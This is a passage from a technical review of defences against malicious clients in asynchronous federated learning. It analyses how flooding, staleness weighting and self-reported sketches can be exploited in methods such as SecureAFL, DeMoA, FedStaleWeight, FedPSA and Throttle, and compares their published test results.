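Extra accounts, by contrast, add votes in SecureAFL but don't change a weighted median if they split the same number of updates and all hold the same vector. For example, 30 updates split among 20 such accounts still have a total weight of 30. A service with reliable identities could therefore prefer equal votes, while one that can limit the total share of Byzantine updates but not the number of accounts could prefer weighting by update count.

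Flooding can still damage SecureAFL in other ways, though Gao and colleagues did not test it and the following is inferred from their algorithm. Every report adds a quotient to the shared list that sets the filter's threshold, so a flooding client can fill the list. If it always sends the same vector, its quotients are zero. Once more than 80% of the list is zeros, the threshold is zero, and the server rejects every honest update that differs at all from the same client's previous one. In the flooding model of Otsuka and colleagues, Byzantine clients send 83% of updates when they report at ten times their normal rate, which is enough to bring the threshold to zero.

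The server would then use only estimates, and the version that did so had an error of 41% even without an attack. Storing just one quotient per client, as Kardam does, would keep clients that flood the server from filling the list.

A flood also makes the server take many steps between honest reports. Without correction, the server would keep reusing the same old gradients, as in the example where $w$ moved past its minimum. The curvature correction should help, but it has to cover a longer distance. If the estimates become less accurate, the honest ones spread further apart and attackers can shift the median more.

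### Memory and computing costs

A plain asynchronous server stores the model and one arriving update. Dahan and Levy's server stores one vector per client, so with $n$ clients and $d$ model parameters, its memory grows in proportion to $nd$. With 1,000 clients, 10 million parameters and four bytes per number, that is 40 GB. For a million phones it would be 40 TB. SecureAFL also stores three changes per client, which raises the 40 GB to 160 GB, not counting the old models it must keep from the clients' last updates. Gao and colleagues measured only 0.456 GB of server memory use in their experiments.

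The server also has to process all these vectors each time an update arrives. The weighted median takes on the order of $dn\log n$ operations, and trimming adds $dn+n\log n$. SecureAFL's estimates take about $n\epsilon d$ operations, where $\epsilon=3$ is the number of stored changes. Dahan and Levy point out that robust synchronous methods need a similar amount of computation. But a synchronous server aggregates once after receiving updates from 1,000 clients, while their asynchronous server would aggregate 1,000 times.

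Gao and colleagues report that SecureAFL ran in 0.03 seconds with 50 clients and 0.06 seconds with 300, for a network of 140,000 parameters. Plain asynchronous training took 0.02 and 0.04 seconds. The work of calculating estimates should grow about sixfold between 50 and 300 clients, but the running time only doubled, so fixed overhead probably accounts for most of it at this size. These timings are a poor guide to systems with thousands of clients or much larger models. A flood would add to the server's load, because each fixed vector takes the attacker almost no effort to send but makes the server calculate $n-1$ estimates.

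Storing updates also reduces clients' privacy. Gao and colleagues note that the server can infer more about a client when it estimates how the client's updates change over time. They suggest adding noise or using secure aggregation, but secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from which the server computes the quotients and estimates.

### Clients that take part only sometimes

Synchronous training has a similar problem when only some clients take part in each round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) also uses stored updates to solve it. In its method, DeMoA, the server selects each client with probability $p$ in each round, and the selected clients all train on the same model.

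Even a small Byzantine minority can then outnumber the honest clients in a round by chance. With 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, this happens in about one round in 13 when $p=0.1$, and in about one in 2,200 when $p=0.5$. No rule that uses only the selected clients' updates can be reliable in such a round. DeMoA applies its robust rule to a stored vector $m_i$ for every client, selected or not, so the Byzantine share in this example is always 20%.

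The server updates the stored vectors in each round:

$$m_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i+\alpha\,g_i & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part}\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much weight a new gradient gets. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, every vector shrinks by 5% per round, so the vector of a client that is absent for ten rounds shrinks to 60% of its original length. A silent attacker's influence therefore fades, unlike in SecureAFL.

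Shrinking every client's vector by the same factor each round avoids the extra noise of a simpler design, which would multiply a vector by $1-\alpha$ only when its client takes part. The expected result after each round is the same in both designs, because a client takes part with probability $p$. But the simpler design makes the amount of shrinking random, which adds a variance of $\alpha^2p(1-p)\lVert m_i\rVert^2$.

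Otsuka and colleagues prove that DeMoA's expected squared gradient falls to order $c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$, the same level as when every client takes part in every round. Infrequent participation slows training but doesn't raise this level. But the proof only holds if the Byzantine share is small. In their example, with $\alpha=1$ and $c=10$, the share must be below $1/(600(1-p))$, or about 0.19% for $p=0.1$. The theorem uses a smaller $\alpha$ in long runs with noisy gradients, which relaxes the limit.

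In the experiments, 20% of clients were Byzantine. DeMoA with centred clipping as the robust rule was the most accurate method in most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including runs with non-identical data. At $p=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, two methods that aggregated only the selected clients collapsed in the first pass over the data, when most of the selected clients were Byzantine. DeMoA performed poorly with some other robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues leave the design of an attack specifically against the stored vectors to future work.

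DeMoA was designed for synchronous rounds, and storing the vectors would not be enough to adapt it to asynchronous training, because its shrinking factor assumes that the server knows how often each client takes part. If client $i$ reports with probability $p_i$ instead of the assumed $p$, and its gradient $g_i$ stays constant, its stored vector settles on average at $(p_i/p)\,g_i$. The stored vector of a client four times slower than assumed would be a quarter as long as its gradient, and that of a client ten times faster would be ten times as long. The server could estimate a separate $p_i$ for each client, but Byzantine clients could then influence their estimates by changing how often they report.

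## Weighting updates by their age and by how often a client reports

A server can weight each update instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Many asynchronous methods base the weight on the update's age. Throttle, published in September 2026, bases it on how often the client has already reported. Attackers can influence both weights because they choose when to report.

### Less weight for late updates

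FedAsync can multiply its mixing weight $\alpha$ by a factor that falls with staleness:

$$s(\tau) = (\tau+1)^{-a}$$

Xie and colleagues used $a=0.5$ in their tests, so an update three steps late gets half the weight of a fresh one, and an update 15 steps late gets a quarter. They also tried a hinge function, which keeps the weight at 1 up to staleness $h$ and then lowers it to $1/(a(\tau-h)+1)$. With $a=10$ and $h=4$, the weight drops from 1 at four steps to 0.09 at five. On CIFAR-10, weights that fell with age always gave better accuracy than a constant $\alpha$.

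Such weights reduce the error from honest late updates. In the earlier one-parameter example, where the correct gradient was 1.0, weights with $a=0.5$ lower the average of the honest updates from 1.85 to 1.5.

The FedAsync tests had no attackers, though, and an attacker can easily send fresh updates. For example, eight honest clients might send updates that are 15 steps late, while two Byzantine clients download the newest model and immediately return a prepared update.

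| Weight | Each honest update | Each Byzantine update | Byzantine part of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| $a=0.5$ | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| $a=1$ | 0.06 | 1 | 80% |
| Hinge, $a=10$, $h=4$ | 0.009 | 1 | 97% |

Attackers can defeat a weighted median if they hold half of the total weight. If a share $p$ of the updates is Byzantine and fresh, attackers reach that half once the weight of each honest update falls to $p/(1-p)$ times that of a fresh update. For $p=1/3$ and $a=0.5$, this happens when honest updates are only three steps late.

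Flooding worsens this because it also makes honest updates more stale. If staleness rises from 10 to about 107 steps, as in the flooding example, an honest client's weight with $a=0.5$ falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while the attackers' share of updates grows.

### More weight for slow clients

Lowering the weight of late updates makes the model fit fast clients' data even more closely. In FedStaleWeight, Ma and colleagues raise the weight of slow clients to give every client the same average influence.

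If client $i$ sends $r_i$ updates per unit of time, the other clients send $\sum_j r_j/r_i - 1$ updates while it trains once. A server with a buffer of $K$ makes one step for every $K$ of these, so the client's expected staleness is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i] = \frac1K\left(\sum_j \frac{r_j}{r_i} - 1\right)$$

It follows that client $i$ sends a share $1/(K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]+1)$ of all updates. The server weights each of its updates by the inverse, $K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]+1$, and then scales the weights in the buffer to add up to 1. It estimates the expected staleness from a moving average of the client's past values. (The printed pseudocode leaves out $K$, which makes the correction weaker.)

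In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, ten fast and five slow clients share a buffer that holds five updates. Suppose the buffer contains four updates from fast clients and one from a slow client, each with its expected staleness.

| Weight | Slow client's share of the step | Each fast client's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% |
| FedAsync's, $a=0.5$ | 10% | 23% |
| FedStaleWeight's | 62.5% | 9% |

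A slow attacker would control this step even if the server took a weighted median. At these speeds, each slow client takes part in about one in 14 steps.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a client that slows down on purpose may control one step almost entirely, but argue that it loses influence overall because it takes part less often. Their formula confirms this for equally fast clients whenever there are more clients than places in the buffer. But they assume that a client wants the most influence on average, and an attacker may prefer to control one step in 14 completely.

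An attacker can also exploit the moving average by reporting slowly until its average staleness is high and then speeding up. Its first quick reports would keep most of the high weight. In both FedAsync and FedStaleWeight, clients send the version number back themselves. Unless the server keeps its own record, an attacker with a fresh update could gain weight under FedStaleWeight by claiming an old version.

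The convergence theorem for FedStaleWeight guarantees little even without attackers. Its bound on the average squared gradient includes a term $4K^2UG^2$ that doesn't shrink with training, where $U$ is the largest squared difference between a client's weight and $1/K$. In the buffer above, the slow client's weight of 0.625 makes this term about $18G^2$, so the bound is looser than the theorem's own assumption that squared gradients are at most $G^2$.

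### Measuring more than the number of steps

The number of missed steps is a crude measure of how outdated an update is, because ten steps may change the model a lot early in training and very little near the end. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FedPSA*, instead compare how the client's model and the server's current model respond to the same inputs:

1. Before training, the server sends all clients a small calibration batch and a random matrix.
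2. After training, a client estimates how much its model's loss on the batch would change if each parameter became zero.
3. It uses the matrix to compress these estimates into a sketch of 16 numbers, and sends the sketch along with its update.
4. The server computes the cosine similarity $\kappa$ between this sketch and the one for its own model. When the buffer is full, it weights each update in proportion to $e^{\kappa/H}$.

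The temperature $H$ determines how much differences in $\kappa$ affect the weights. It starts at 5.5 and falls towards 0.5 as updates get shorter. If one of five updates has $\kappa=1$ and the others have $\kappa=0$, that update's share of the step is 23% at the start and up to 65% late in training.

FedPSA had the best accuracy in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and data distribution, and FedBuff was slightly ahead in the other three. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, FedPSA reached 61.8%, FedBuff 58.1% and FedAsync 47.3%. But for single updates, the correlation between $\kappa$ and the agreement between the client's and the server's gradients was only 0.19. It rose to 0.76 when Lu and colleagues averaged updates with similar values of $\kappa$, but the server has to weight each of the five updates in its buffer individually.

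Lu and colleagues did not test their design against attackers, and it is easy to exploit because the client computes the sketch itself. The client has the batch, the matrix and the server's model, so it can download the newest model, send that model's sketch and attach any update it likes. Its $\kappa$ will be close to 1 however old the update is, so a slow attacker isn't penalized for its delay. The server could compute the sketches itself from the clients' models, but this would require extra gradient calculations for every update.

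Attackers can also lower the temperature, which makes a high $\kappa$ worth more. The server sets

$$H = 5\,\frac{M}{M_0} + 0.5$$

where $M$ is the average squared length of the last 50 updates and $M_0$ is that average when the first 50 have arrived. If one of those first 50 updates is 100 times as long as the rest, $M_0$ becomes about 200 times too large. $H$ then stays near 0.5 for the rest of training.

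### Throttle: less weight for each repeated report

An attacker that reports often benefits twice from FedAsync's weights, since it sends more updates and each one is fresh. Otsuka and colleagues designed Throttle to make repeated reports count for less and less. Training runs in rounds:

1. All clients start from the same model.
2. When a client reports for the first time in the round, the server applies centred clipping to that update alone and makes a step with weight $1/n$.
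3. For further reports from the same client, the server shortens the update to a maximum length $\lambda$ and uses weights of $1/q$, $1/q^2$, $1/q^3$ and so on, with $q$ above 1.
4. After each step, the server sends the new model to the client that reported.
5. When every client has reported at least once, the server sends the current model to all of them and resets their counts. Clients abandon any unfinished computation.

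A server can't make single updates robust without outside information. Step 2 uses an anchor $v$, which is the average of the previous round's first reports, scaled down to length $G$ if it is longer. The anchor lets the server apply each client's centred clipping term as it arrives, and by the end of the round the terms add up to the centred clipping of all $n$ first reports. Those reports all come from the same model, so staleness doesn't widen their spread.

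The following table shows one round with clients A, B and C, which need 2, 5 and 9 minutes per update. The weights multiply the step size $\eta$.

| Minute | Client | Weight, q = 1.5 | Weight, q = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | A | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | B | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | A | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 8 | A | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 9 | C | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At $q=6$, A has 44% of the total weight, compared with 67% in plain asynchronous training. At $q=1.5$ it has 72%, which is more than without throttling, because the first repeat weighs twice as much as a first report. The gap between these two weights grows with the number of clients. With $n=25$ and $q=1.5$, a first report weighs 0.04 and the first repeat 0.67. Throttle therefore limits how much a client can gain from flooding, but doesn't always make clients more equal. If A sent a thousand updates in those nine minutes, its share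 at $q=1.5$ would rise only from 72% to 78%.

The restart also wastes some work. At minute 9, B has been training for four minutes and A for one, and both have to start again.

### The convergence theorem and its remaining error

Otsuka and colleagues measure progress in effective steps, $T_{\text{eff}}$. Each round counts as one effective step for its first reports, plus the total weight of its repeats. The restart ratio $\theta$ is the number of rounds divided by $T_{\text{eff}}$. For a suitable step size, the expected squared gradient is at most of order

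$$\left(c\delta\sigma^2+\frac{G^2b^2}{(q-1)^2}\right)\theta + \sqrt{\frac{L\sigma^2F}{T_{\text{eff}}}\left(1-\theta+\frac{\theta}{n-b}\right)} + \left(\frac{LF}{T_{\text{eff}}}\right)^{2/3}\!A^{1/3} + \frac{LF}{T_{\text{eff}}}$$

$$A=(1-\theta)\left((n-1)^2G^2+c\delta\sigma^2+\frac{G^2b^2}{(q-1)^2}\right)$$

The loss may be non-convex, but all clients must draw their data from the same distribution, and honest clients' gradients must have length at most $G$.

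As $q$ goes to infinity, the weight on repeats goes to 0 and $\theta$ goes to 1. The bound becomes the usual one for synchronous robust training, with a remaining error of order $c\delta\sigma^2$. If instead there are no attackers and $q$ approaches 1, the bound approaches the rate for plain asynchronous SGD given earlier.

Between these limits, the attackers' repeats leave an error of $\theta G^2b^2/(q-1)^2$. A Byzantine client's repeats have a total weight of at most $1/(q-1)$ in each round, and each repeat has length at most $G$, so $b$ attackers together can push the model off course by a distance of order $\eta Gb/(q-1)$ per round. The error remains even if honest gradients contain no noise, so Otsuka and colleagues say that momentum or other noise reduction alone can't remove it.

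The bound is informative only if $q$ is large enough to bring the error below $G^2$, because the theorem already assumes that squared gradients are no larger than that. The table gives the error as a multiple of $G^2$ for $n=25$ and $b=5$, ignoring constants. The restart ratio is lowest, at $(q-1)/(q-1+n)$, when every client sends many repeats in each round.

| q | θ = 1 | Only the attackers send many repeats | Every client sends many repeats |
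|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,500 | 49 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The error falls below $G^2$ only if $q$ is above 6 at a restart ratio of 1, or above about 1.96 at the most favourable ratio. A ratio of 1 is too pessimistic for a flood, because the attackers' own repeats raise $T_{\text{eff}}$. If only the attackers send many repeats, $q$ has to be above about 4.1. The proof also multiplies this error by 34, which raises the thresholds of 6 and 1.96 to about 30 and 20, where Throttle is almost synchronous. The constant may be loose, but the theorem doesn't support values of $q$ close to 1.

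### A test with 40 workers and no attackers

Otsuka and colleagues used such values, running Throttle at $q=1.1$ and $q=1.5$ in the least-squares test mentioned earlier. The 40 workers were separate processes on a 20-core computer. Each method had a budget of 32,000 gradients, including those that Throttle discarded. They tuned the step size separately for each method and used no clipping.

| Method | Final loss above the minimum |
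|---|---|
| BASGD | 0.0089 |
| BASGDm | 0.0070 |
| Synchronous SGD | 0.0035 |
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 0.00014 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 0.0000071 |
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 0.0000026 |

Throttle did far better than plain asynchronous training even though no clients were Byzantine. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the larger step size that throttling allows. They also say that $q=1.1$ gave the lowest final loss, but the averages they report, shown here, are lower at $q=1.5$. The spread between runs at $q=1.1$ was as large as the average, so the test doesn't show which value is better.

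In a second version, one worker slept for 100 times its computing time after each gradient, and Throttle needed hardly any more gradients. But this worker supplied 1.7% of the gradients, where an equal share would be 2.5%, so it was only about a third slower than average. If a client really were 100 times slower, every other client would send about 100 reports per round. At $q=1.5$, a client has used 98% of its possible repeat weight after ten repeats, so the model would barely move for the remaining nine tenths of the round. The experiment wouldn't have detected this lost time because it measured loss per gradient.

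### Tests under attack

The attack tests used MNIST, with 16,000 honest updates per run. They again used only $q=1.1$ and $q=1.5$, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes that clipping leaves honest repeats unchanged, but the experiments shortened all repeats to length 1, which typically changed the honest ones. First reports had a clipping radius of 100.

In the flooding tests, the fixed or random vectors from Byzantine clients had length 10. Throttle kept accuracy high even when 94% of the updates were Byzantine, partly because of the test settings. With 25 clients and $q=1.5$, a flooding client can move the model by at most $10/25+2=2.4$ times the step size in a round, however many updates it sends. The 20 honest clients can together move it much further if their gradients agree.

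Dahan and Levy's method did worse under flooding. In all but the mildest flood, the attackers sent more than half of the updates, so the method had no guarantee. BASGDm also did worse under flooding when the attackers always sent the same vector. This is more surprising, because five attackers can contaminate at most five of its 11 buffers. Its time limit for reassigning clients to buffers may explain the result. If the limit of 20 in these tests counted arrivals, a flood would reach it before slow honest clients could report.

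Throttle's weak result mentioned earlier came under the Fall of Empires attack (also called Empire), in which attackers send −6 times the honest average. Throttle reached only about 60% accuracy, far below Dahan and Levy's method and BASGDm, which reached 96.0%. Without an attack, all of these methods reached about 99%. Otsuka and colleagues note that the two better methods use momentum, and expect that adding momentum to Throttle and tuning its clipping radius would narrow the gap.

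The clipping settings probably account for part of it. A radius of 100 is too large to affect ordinary first reports. With 20 honest clients out of 25, the honest first reports add up to 0.8 times the honest average, while the attackers' add up to $-6\times5/25=-1.2$ times, so together they move the model the wrong way. But this can't be the full explanation, because attackers who multiply their gradients by −10 would also move the model the wrong way, and Otsuka and colleagues name only Empire as an exception.

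The repeats may explain the difference. An Empire attacker's repeat is built from an average over many honest clients, which contains little noise, so it still points directly against training after the server clips it to length 1. An honest gradient is computed on only 16 images and is mostly noise, so only a small part of its clipped length helps training.

### One silent client

As explained earlier, a single silent client can keep a Throttle round open until training nearly stops. Otsuka and colleagues didn't test this case, so what follows is an inference from their algorithm.

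The server could end the round once $n-b$ clients have reported, but the restart could then exclude slow honest clients. If all five attackers report quickly, the round ends after the 15 fastest honest clients have reported. The other five honest clients have to abandon their work and start again from the new model. If the same five are slowest every round, they never finish an update, and the model learns nothing from their data.

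Letting clients finish their work across rounds would avoid this. But their first reports would then be based on older models, and that staleness would again widen the spread among honest updates.

### Should frequent clients count for more or for less?

Dahan and Levy give a client more weight each time it reports, while Throttle gives less weight to each further update from the same client. In the earlier example with four clients, C sent 60 of the 100 updates. If all 100 arrive in one Throttle round with $q=1.5$, the clients end up with almost equal weight.

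| Byzantine clients | Share of clients | Share of weight, Dahan and Levy | Share of weight, Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 60% | 25% |

Dahan and Levy's weights work when Byzantine clients are numerous but slow and fail when they are few but fast, because the method assumes that these clients always send less than half of the updates. Throttle's weights work in the second case and fail in the first, because Throttle assumes that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine.

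When everyone is honest, counting reports makes better use of the data, because the estimates from Dahan and Levy's clients improve with every report. Throttle gives up much of this advantage. If a client's gradients have independent noise and the model barely moves during the round, its repeats reduce the noise only as much as

$$\frac{q+1}{q-1}$$

equally weighted gradients would, even if it sends hundreds. That is 21 gradients at $q=1.1$, five at $q=1.5$ and 1.4 at $q=6$. Stronger protection against flooding therefore means learning less from fast honest clients.

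Dahan and Levy's choice suits a server that can limit the attackers' share of updates. Throttle suits a server that can't control how often clients report but can check their identities, which matters because each extra account gets its own allowance of weight. If an attacker goes from five accounts to ten while $n$, $q$ and $\theta$ stay the same, the remaining error in Throttle's bound quadruples.

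## Checking that a defence works

Most tests of asynchronous defences use simulated clients. The researcher has to decide which client reports next and how stale its update is, and these choices determine which weaknesses the test can reveal. If every client reports equally often, for instance, the test can't show whether a defence withstands flooding.

### How tests simulate delay

Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL in a simulation where, at each step, the server picked a client and a recent model version at random, and the client trained on that version. By default, the version was at most 10 steps old. They took this procedure from the papers on Zeno++ and AFLGuard.

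Every client is then equally fast, and its staleness doesn't depend on its device or data. The attacker also can't choose when its updates arrive. The simulation has no clock, so it can't show how long training takes.

The simulated staleness is low for 50 clients, the number in the main tests. When $n$ clients train without pausing, average staleness is about $n-1$, which is 49 for 50 clients. The tests draw staleness uniformly from 0 to 10, so it averages 5, as it would with six clients. They therefore resemble a service where only about six of the 50 clients train at any one time.

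A simulation can instead give each client a speed and let the staleness follow from those speeds. In the flooding tests of Otsuka and colleagues, the fastest honest client reports 15 times as often as the slowest. Their appendix lists 15 honest and five Byzantine clients. With that setup and no flooding, the slowest honest client's updates are about 179 steps late on average, and the fastest honest client's are about 11 steps late. The attacker can also report more often.

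These tests also make simplifying assumptions. Messages arrive instantly, and clients report at random times as Poisson processes, which are memoryless. A client that has worked for nine minutes is therefore no closer to reporting than one that has just started. Throttle makes clients abandon unfinished work at the end of each round. Under this assumption, restarting doesn't delay their next report on average, but a real client that was nearly finished would lose almost a whole computation.

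For attacks without flooding, Otsuka and colleagues used the schedule from Dahan and Levy's code, in which every third arrival is Byzantine. Any ten consecutive arrivals therefore contain three or four Byzantine updates. If each arrival were independently Byzantine with probability 1/3, six or more of ten would be Byzantine 7.7% of the time. The regular schedule would thus make a method that fills a shared buffer look safer than it is.

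Some tests run real processes, as Yang and Li did in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*. In their language task, the added delay followed an exponential distribution, so the slowest of the 30 workers probably took about five times as long as the fastest. In the least-squares test by Otsuka and colleagues, the 40 processes competed for processor cores, so some gradients arrived far more than 40 steps late. Tests with real processes include the server's computing time, but the workers in both tests stayed online throughout, which phones don't.

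| How updates arrive | Tests | What the tests can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random client and random staleness | Gao and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (Zeno++) | Flooding, harm to slow clients, training time |
| Unequal speeds, fixed Byzantine share of updates | Dahan and Levy, Otsuka and colleagues (attacks without flooding) | Flooding, bursts of Byzantine updates |
| Unequal speeds, attacker sets its own rate | Otsuka and colleagues (flooding) | Network delay, time lost to restarts |
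| Real processes with unequal delays | Yang and Li, Otsuka and colleagues (least squares) | Clients that go offline |

### Error rate and attack success rate

The error rate is the share of ordinary test examples that the model classifies wrongly. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 90%. For backdoor attacks, researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of examples containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

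Neither the success rate nor the error rate is enough alone. With ten classes, a model that puts every image in the attacker's class has a success rate of 100% and an error rate of 90%, but anyone testing it would notice that it has collapsed. Kardam had these two values in Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, under a backdoor attack that splits the trigger among several clients. A model that guesses at random has a success rate of only about 10%, but it is just as useless.

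A backdoor attack can succeed while barely changing the model's error. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of images, the undefended model's error was 61% without an attack and 62% after a backdoor attack that succeeded on every targeted example.

### The 2026 comparison of seven methods

Gao and colleagues compared SecureAFL with plain asynchronous training and five other defences, using ten attacks and five datasets. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they simulated 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. About half of each client's data came from one class. Zeno++, AFLGuard and Sageflow, which test updates against trusted data, received 100 clean examples drawn at random from all clients' data.

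The table gives error rates in percent, first for Fashion-MNIST and then for CIFAR-10. Under sign flipping, malicious clients multiply their updates by −1. The last column gives the success rate of a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 in which the malicious clients also enlarge their updates.

| Method | No attack | Sign flipping | Min-Max | Adaptive | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 / 22 | 41 / 48 | 90 / 84 | 90 / 86 | 100 |
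| Kardam | 17 / 25 | 18 / 33 | 62 / 82 | 90 / 87 | 42 |
| BASGD | 14 / 29 | 18 / 42 | 79 / 88 | 90 / 89 | 97 |
| Sageflow | 14 / 28 | 16 / 58 | 90 / 85 | 90 / 81 | 100 |
| Zeno++ | 17 / 23 | 19 / 33 | 30 / 34 | 33 / 32 | 54 |
| AFLGuard | 22 / 25 | 34 / 37 | 33 / 39 | 35 / 37 | 26 |
| SecureAFL | 12 / 23 | 13 / 29 | 15 / 32 | 18 / 35 | 3 |

SecureAFL has the lowest error in every attacked column except CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack, where its error is 35% and Zeno++'s is 32%. Each figure is an average of five runs whose standard deviation was at most 3 points, so the standard error of a difference between two methods could be as high as 1.9 points. A gap of 3 points may therefore be due to chance, but SecureAFL's 15-point lead over Zeno++ on Fashion-MNIST is too large to be chance.

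Gao and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at SecureAFL, so the other methods' results don't show their worst case. Fang and colleagues used an adaptive attack designed against AFLGuard, and Zeno++ had an error of 77% on CIFAR-10 even with representative trusted data. On Tiny-ImageNet, Gao and colleagues' attack didn't harm even the undefended model, whose error was 60% with the attack and 61% without. SecureAFL's 62% error under that attack therefore isn't evidence that it is robust.

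The AFLGuard results also need some caution. Gao and colleagues describe AFLGuard as accepting updates that point broadly the same way as the server's reference, whereas the published method limits how far an update can be from the reference. If their code follows their description, they tested a different defence. With no attack, AFLGuard raised the error on Fashion-MNIST by 10 points in their comparison, but by only 2 points in Fang and colleagues' own tests. A different defence could explain this gap, but so could a poorly chosen threshold.

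Training under attack can go worse with a defence than without one. On the Udacity dataset, ten clients, each representing a driving company, train a model to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. With SecureAFL, the model's root-mean-square error was 0.17 without an attack and at most 0.18 under four attacks. With Zeno++, training diverged under three of the four attacks. One of those three was sign flipping, under which training with no defence had an error of 0.29.

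### Longer delays, more attackers and more varied data

Gao and colleagues also varied the conditions on Fashion-MNIST, and SecureAFL's error stayed low throughout. When they raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50 steps, Kardam's error under random-noise updates rose sharply once the maximum passed 20 steps, and approached that of guessing. BASGD also became unstable. They report that AFLGuard got notably worse with delay, although Fang and colleagues found almost no change over the same range on MNIST. Even a maximum delay of 50 steps gives an average delay of only 25, about half the average that 50 clients would produce by training continuously.

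With 20 of 50 clients (40%) malicious, SecureAFL still had the lowest error of the methods tested. This is within the limit of its theorem, which allows up to 24 attackers among 50 clients. Kardam failed at 40%, as its theory predicts, because its limit is one third.

Gao and colleagues made the clients' data differ more from one another by drawing up to 90% of each client's examples from one class. The errors of Zeno++ and AFLGuard then rose sharply, even under simple attacks. Gao and colleagues attribute this to trusted data that no longer match the clients' data. However, the server still draws its trusted examples from all clients' data combined, and that mixture doesn't change. Each client's data move further from the mixture, so honest gradients agree less with the server's reference. If this disagreement causes the errors, both methods should also reject honest updates more often when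 there is no attack.

SecureAFL's error also hardly changed between 50 and 300 clients. The maximum delay stayed at 10, so the arriving updates were no staler with 300 clients. The stored updates were older, because when the server picks among $n$ clients at random, a client's last report is on average about $n$ steps old. The experiment therefore tests SecureAFL's estimates for absent clients more than its handling of late arrivals.

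### Why studies disagree about Kardam

Kardam looks like a working defence in some studies and a useless one in others.

| Test | Factor applied to attackers' updates | Byzantine clients | Result for Kardam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaskinos and colleagues | −10 | 3 of 10 | Rejected every Byzantine gradient |
| Yang and Li, CIFAR-10 | −10 | 3 of 30 | Did not converge |
| Cox and colleagues, MNIST | −10 | 10 of 40 | 36% accuracy, and the run stopped early |
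| Gao and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | −1 | 10 of 50 | 18% error, against 17% without an attack |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −1 | 10 of 50 | 33% error, against 25% without an attack |

Yang and Li's "negative gradient" attack and Gao and colleagues' "sign flipping" attack both reverse the update, but the negative-gradient attack also makes it ten times longer. As explained earlier, that is enough to reverse training in Yang and Li's test if the filter rejects the same proportion of honest and Byzantine updates. In Gao and colleagues' test, where a fifth of the updates are Byzantine, the average update accepted by the same filter would be $0.8g-0.2g=0.6g$, where $g$ is the honest gradient, and training would continue at 60% of its normal speed. To reverse training, the reversed updates would have to be more than four times as long as the honest ones. A filter that couldn't tell honest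 updates from Byzantine ones could therefore appear to pass Gao and colleagues' test, although it would fail Yang and Li's.

Yang and Li's counts support this explanation. The table shows them for three values of $b$, the number of Byzantine workers that Kardam assumes. Each cell gives the percentage of honest gradients that Kardam rejected, then the percentage of Byzantine gradients that it rejected.

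| Assumed b | Frequency filter | Quotient test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2 / 10.8 | 41.0 / 40.3 | 51.1 / 51.1 |
| 8 | 28.3 / 28.4 | 28.3 / 28.1 | 56.5 / 56.4 |
| 14 | 85.1 / 84.8 | 3.9 / 4.3 | 89.1 / 89.1 |

The frequency filter looks only at who sent a gradient, so it should reject equal proportions of honest and Byzantine gradients when Byzantine clients report at ordinary rates. The quotient test is meant to recognise bad gradients, but it did no better than chance. At $b=14$, the frequency filter requires any 29 successive accepted gradients to come from 29 different clients out of 30, so fast clients lose most of their gradients while the server waits for slow ones.

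Still, the difference in scale can't explain everything. In Gao and colleagues' test, Kardam's error under sign flipping was 18%, far below the undefended model's 41%, so Kardam must have done more than reject updates at random. The clients in that test were equally fast and had different data, while Yang and Li's workers had unequal speeds and similar data. The initial step sizes also differed by a factor of ten. No published test changes these settings one at a time.

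Unequal client speeds may greatly affect the results. In the MNIST simulation by Otsuka and colleagues, Kardam reached only 70.3% accuracy with no attack, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points between runs, while the other methods reached about 99%. In tests like this, a low score under attack is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Two independent groups reported the failures against the −10 attack, which is stronger than sign flipping, so those failures are stronger evidence than Kardam's good result under sign flipping.

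### Test 1: accuracy without an attack

Someone choosing a defence should first run it with only honest clients and compare it with plain asynchronous training. The defence fails this test if it lowers accuracy by more than the operator can accept. Gao and colleagues, Yang and Li, and Otsuka and colleagues all report this comparison. On CIFAR-100, for example, Sageflow raised the error from 43% with plain asynchronous training to 56%.

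The defence must keep the settings it would have under attack, which BASGD did not in Cox and colleagues' tests.

Each method also needs its own step size. The table gives MNIST accuracy in percent without an attack, from Otsuka and colleagues' search over three step sizes.

| Method | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASGD | 94.4 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Dahan and Levy's method, weighted median | 99.1 | 99.2 | 10.6 |
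| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 |

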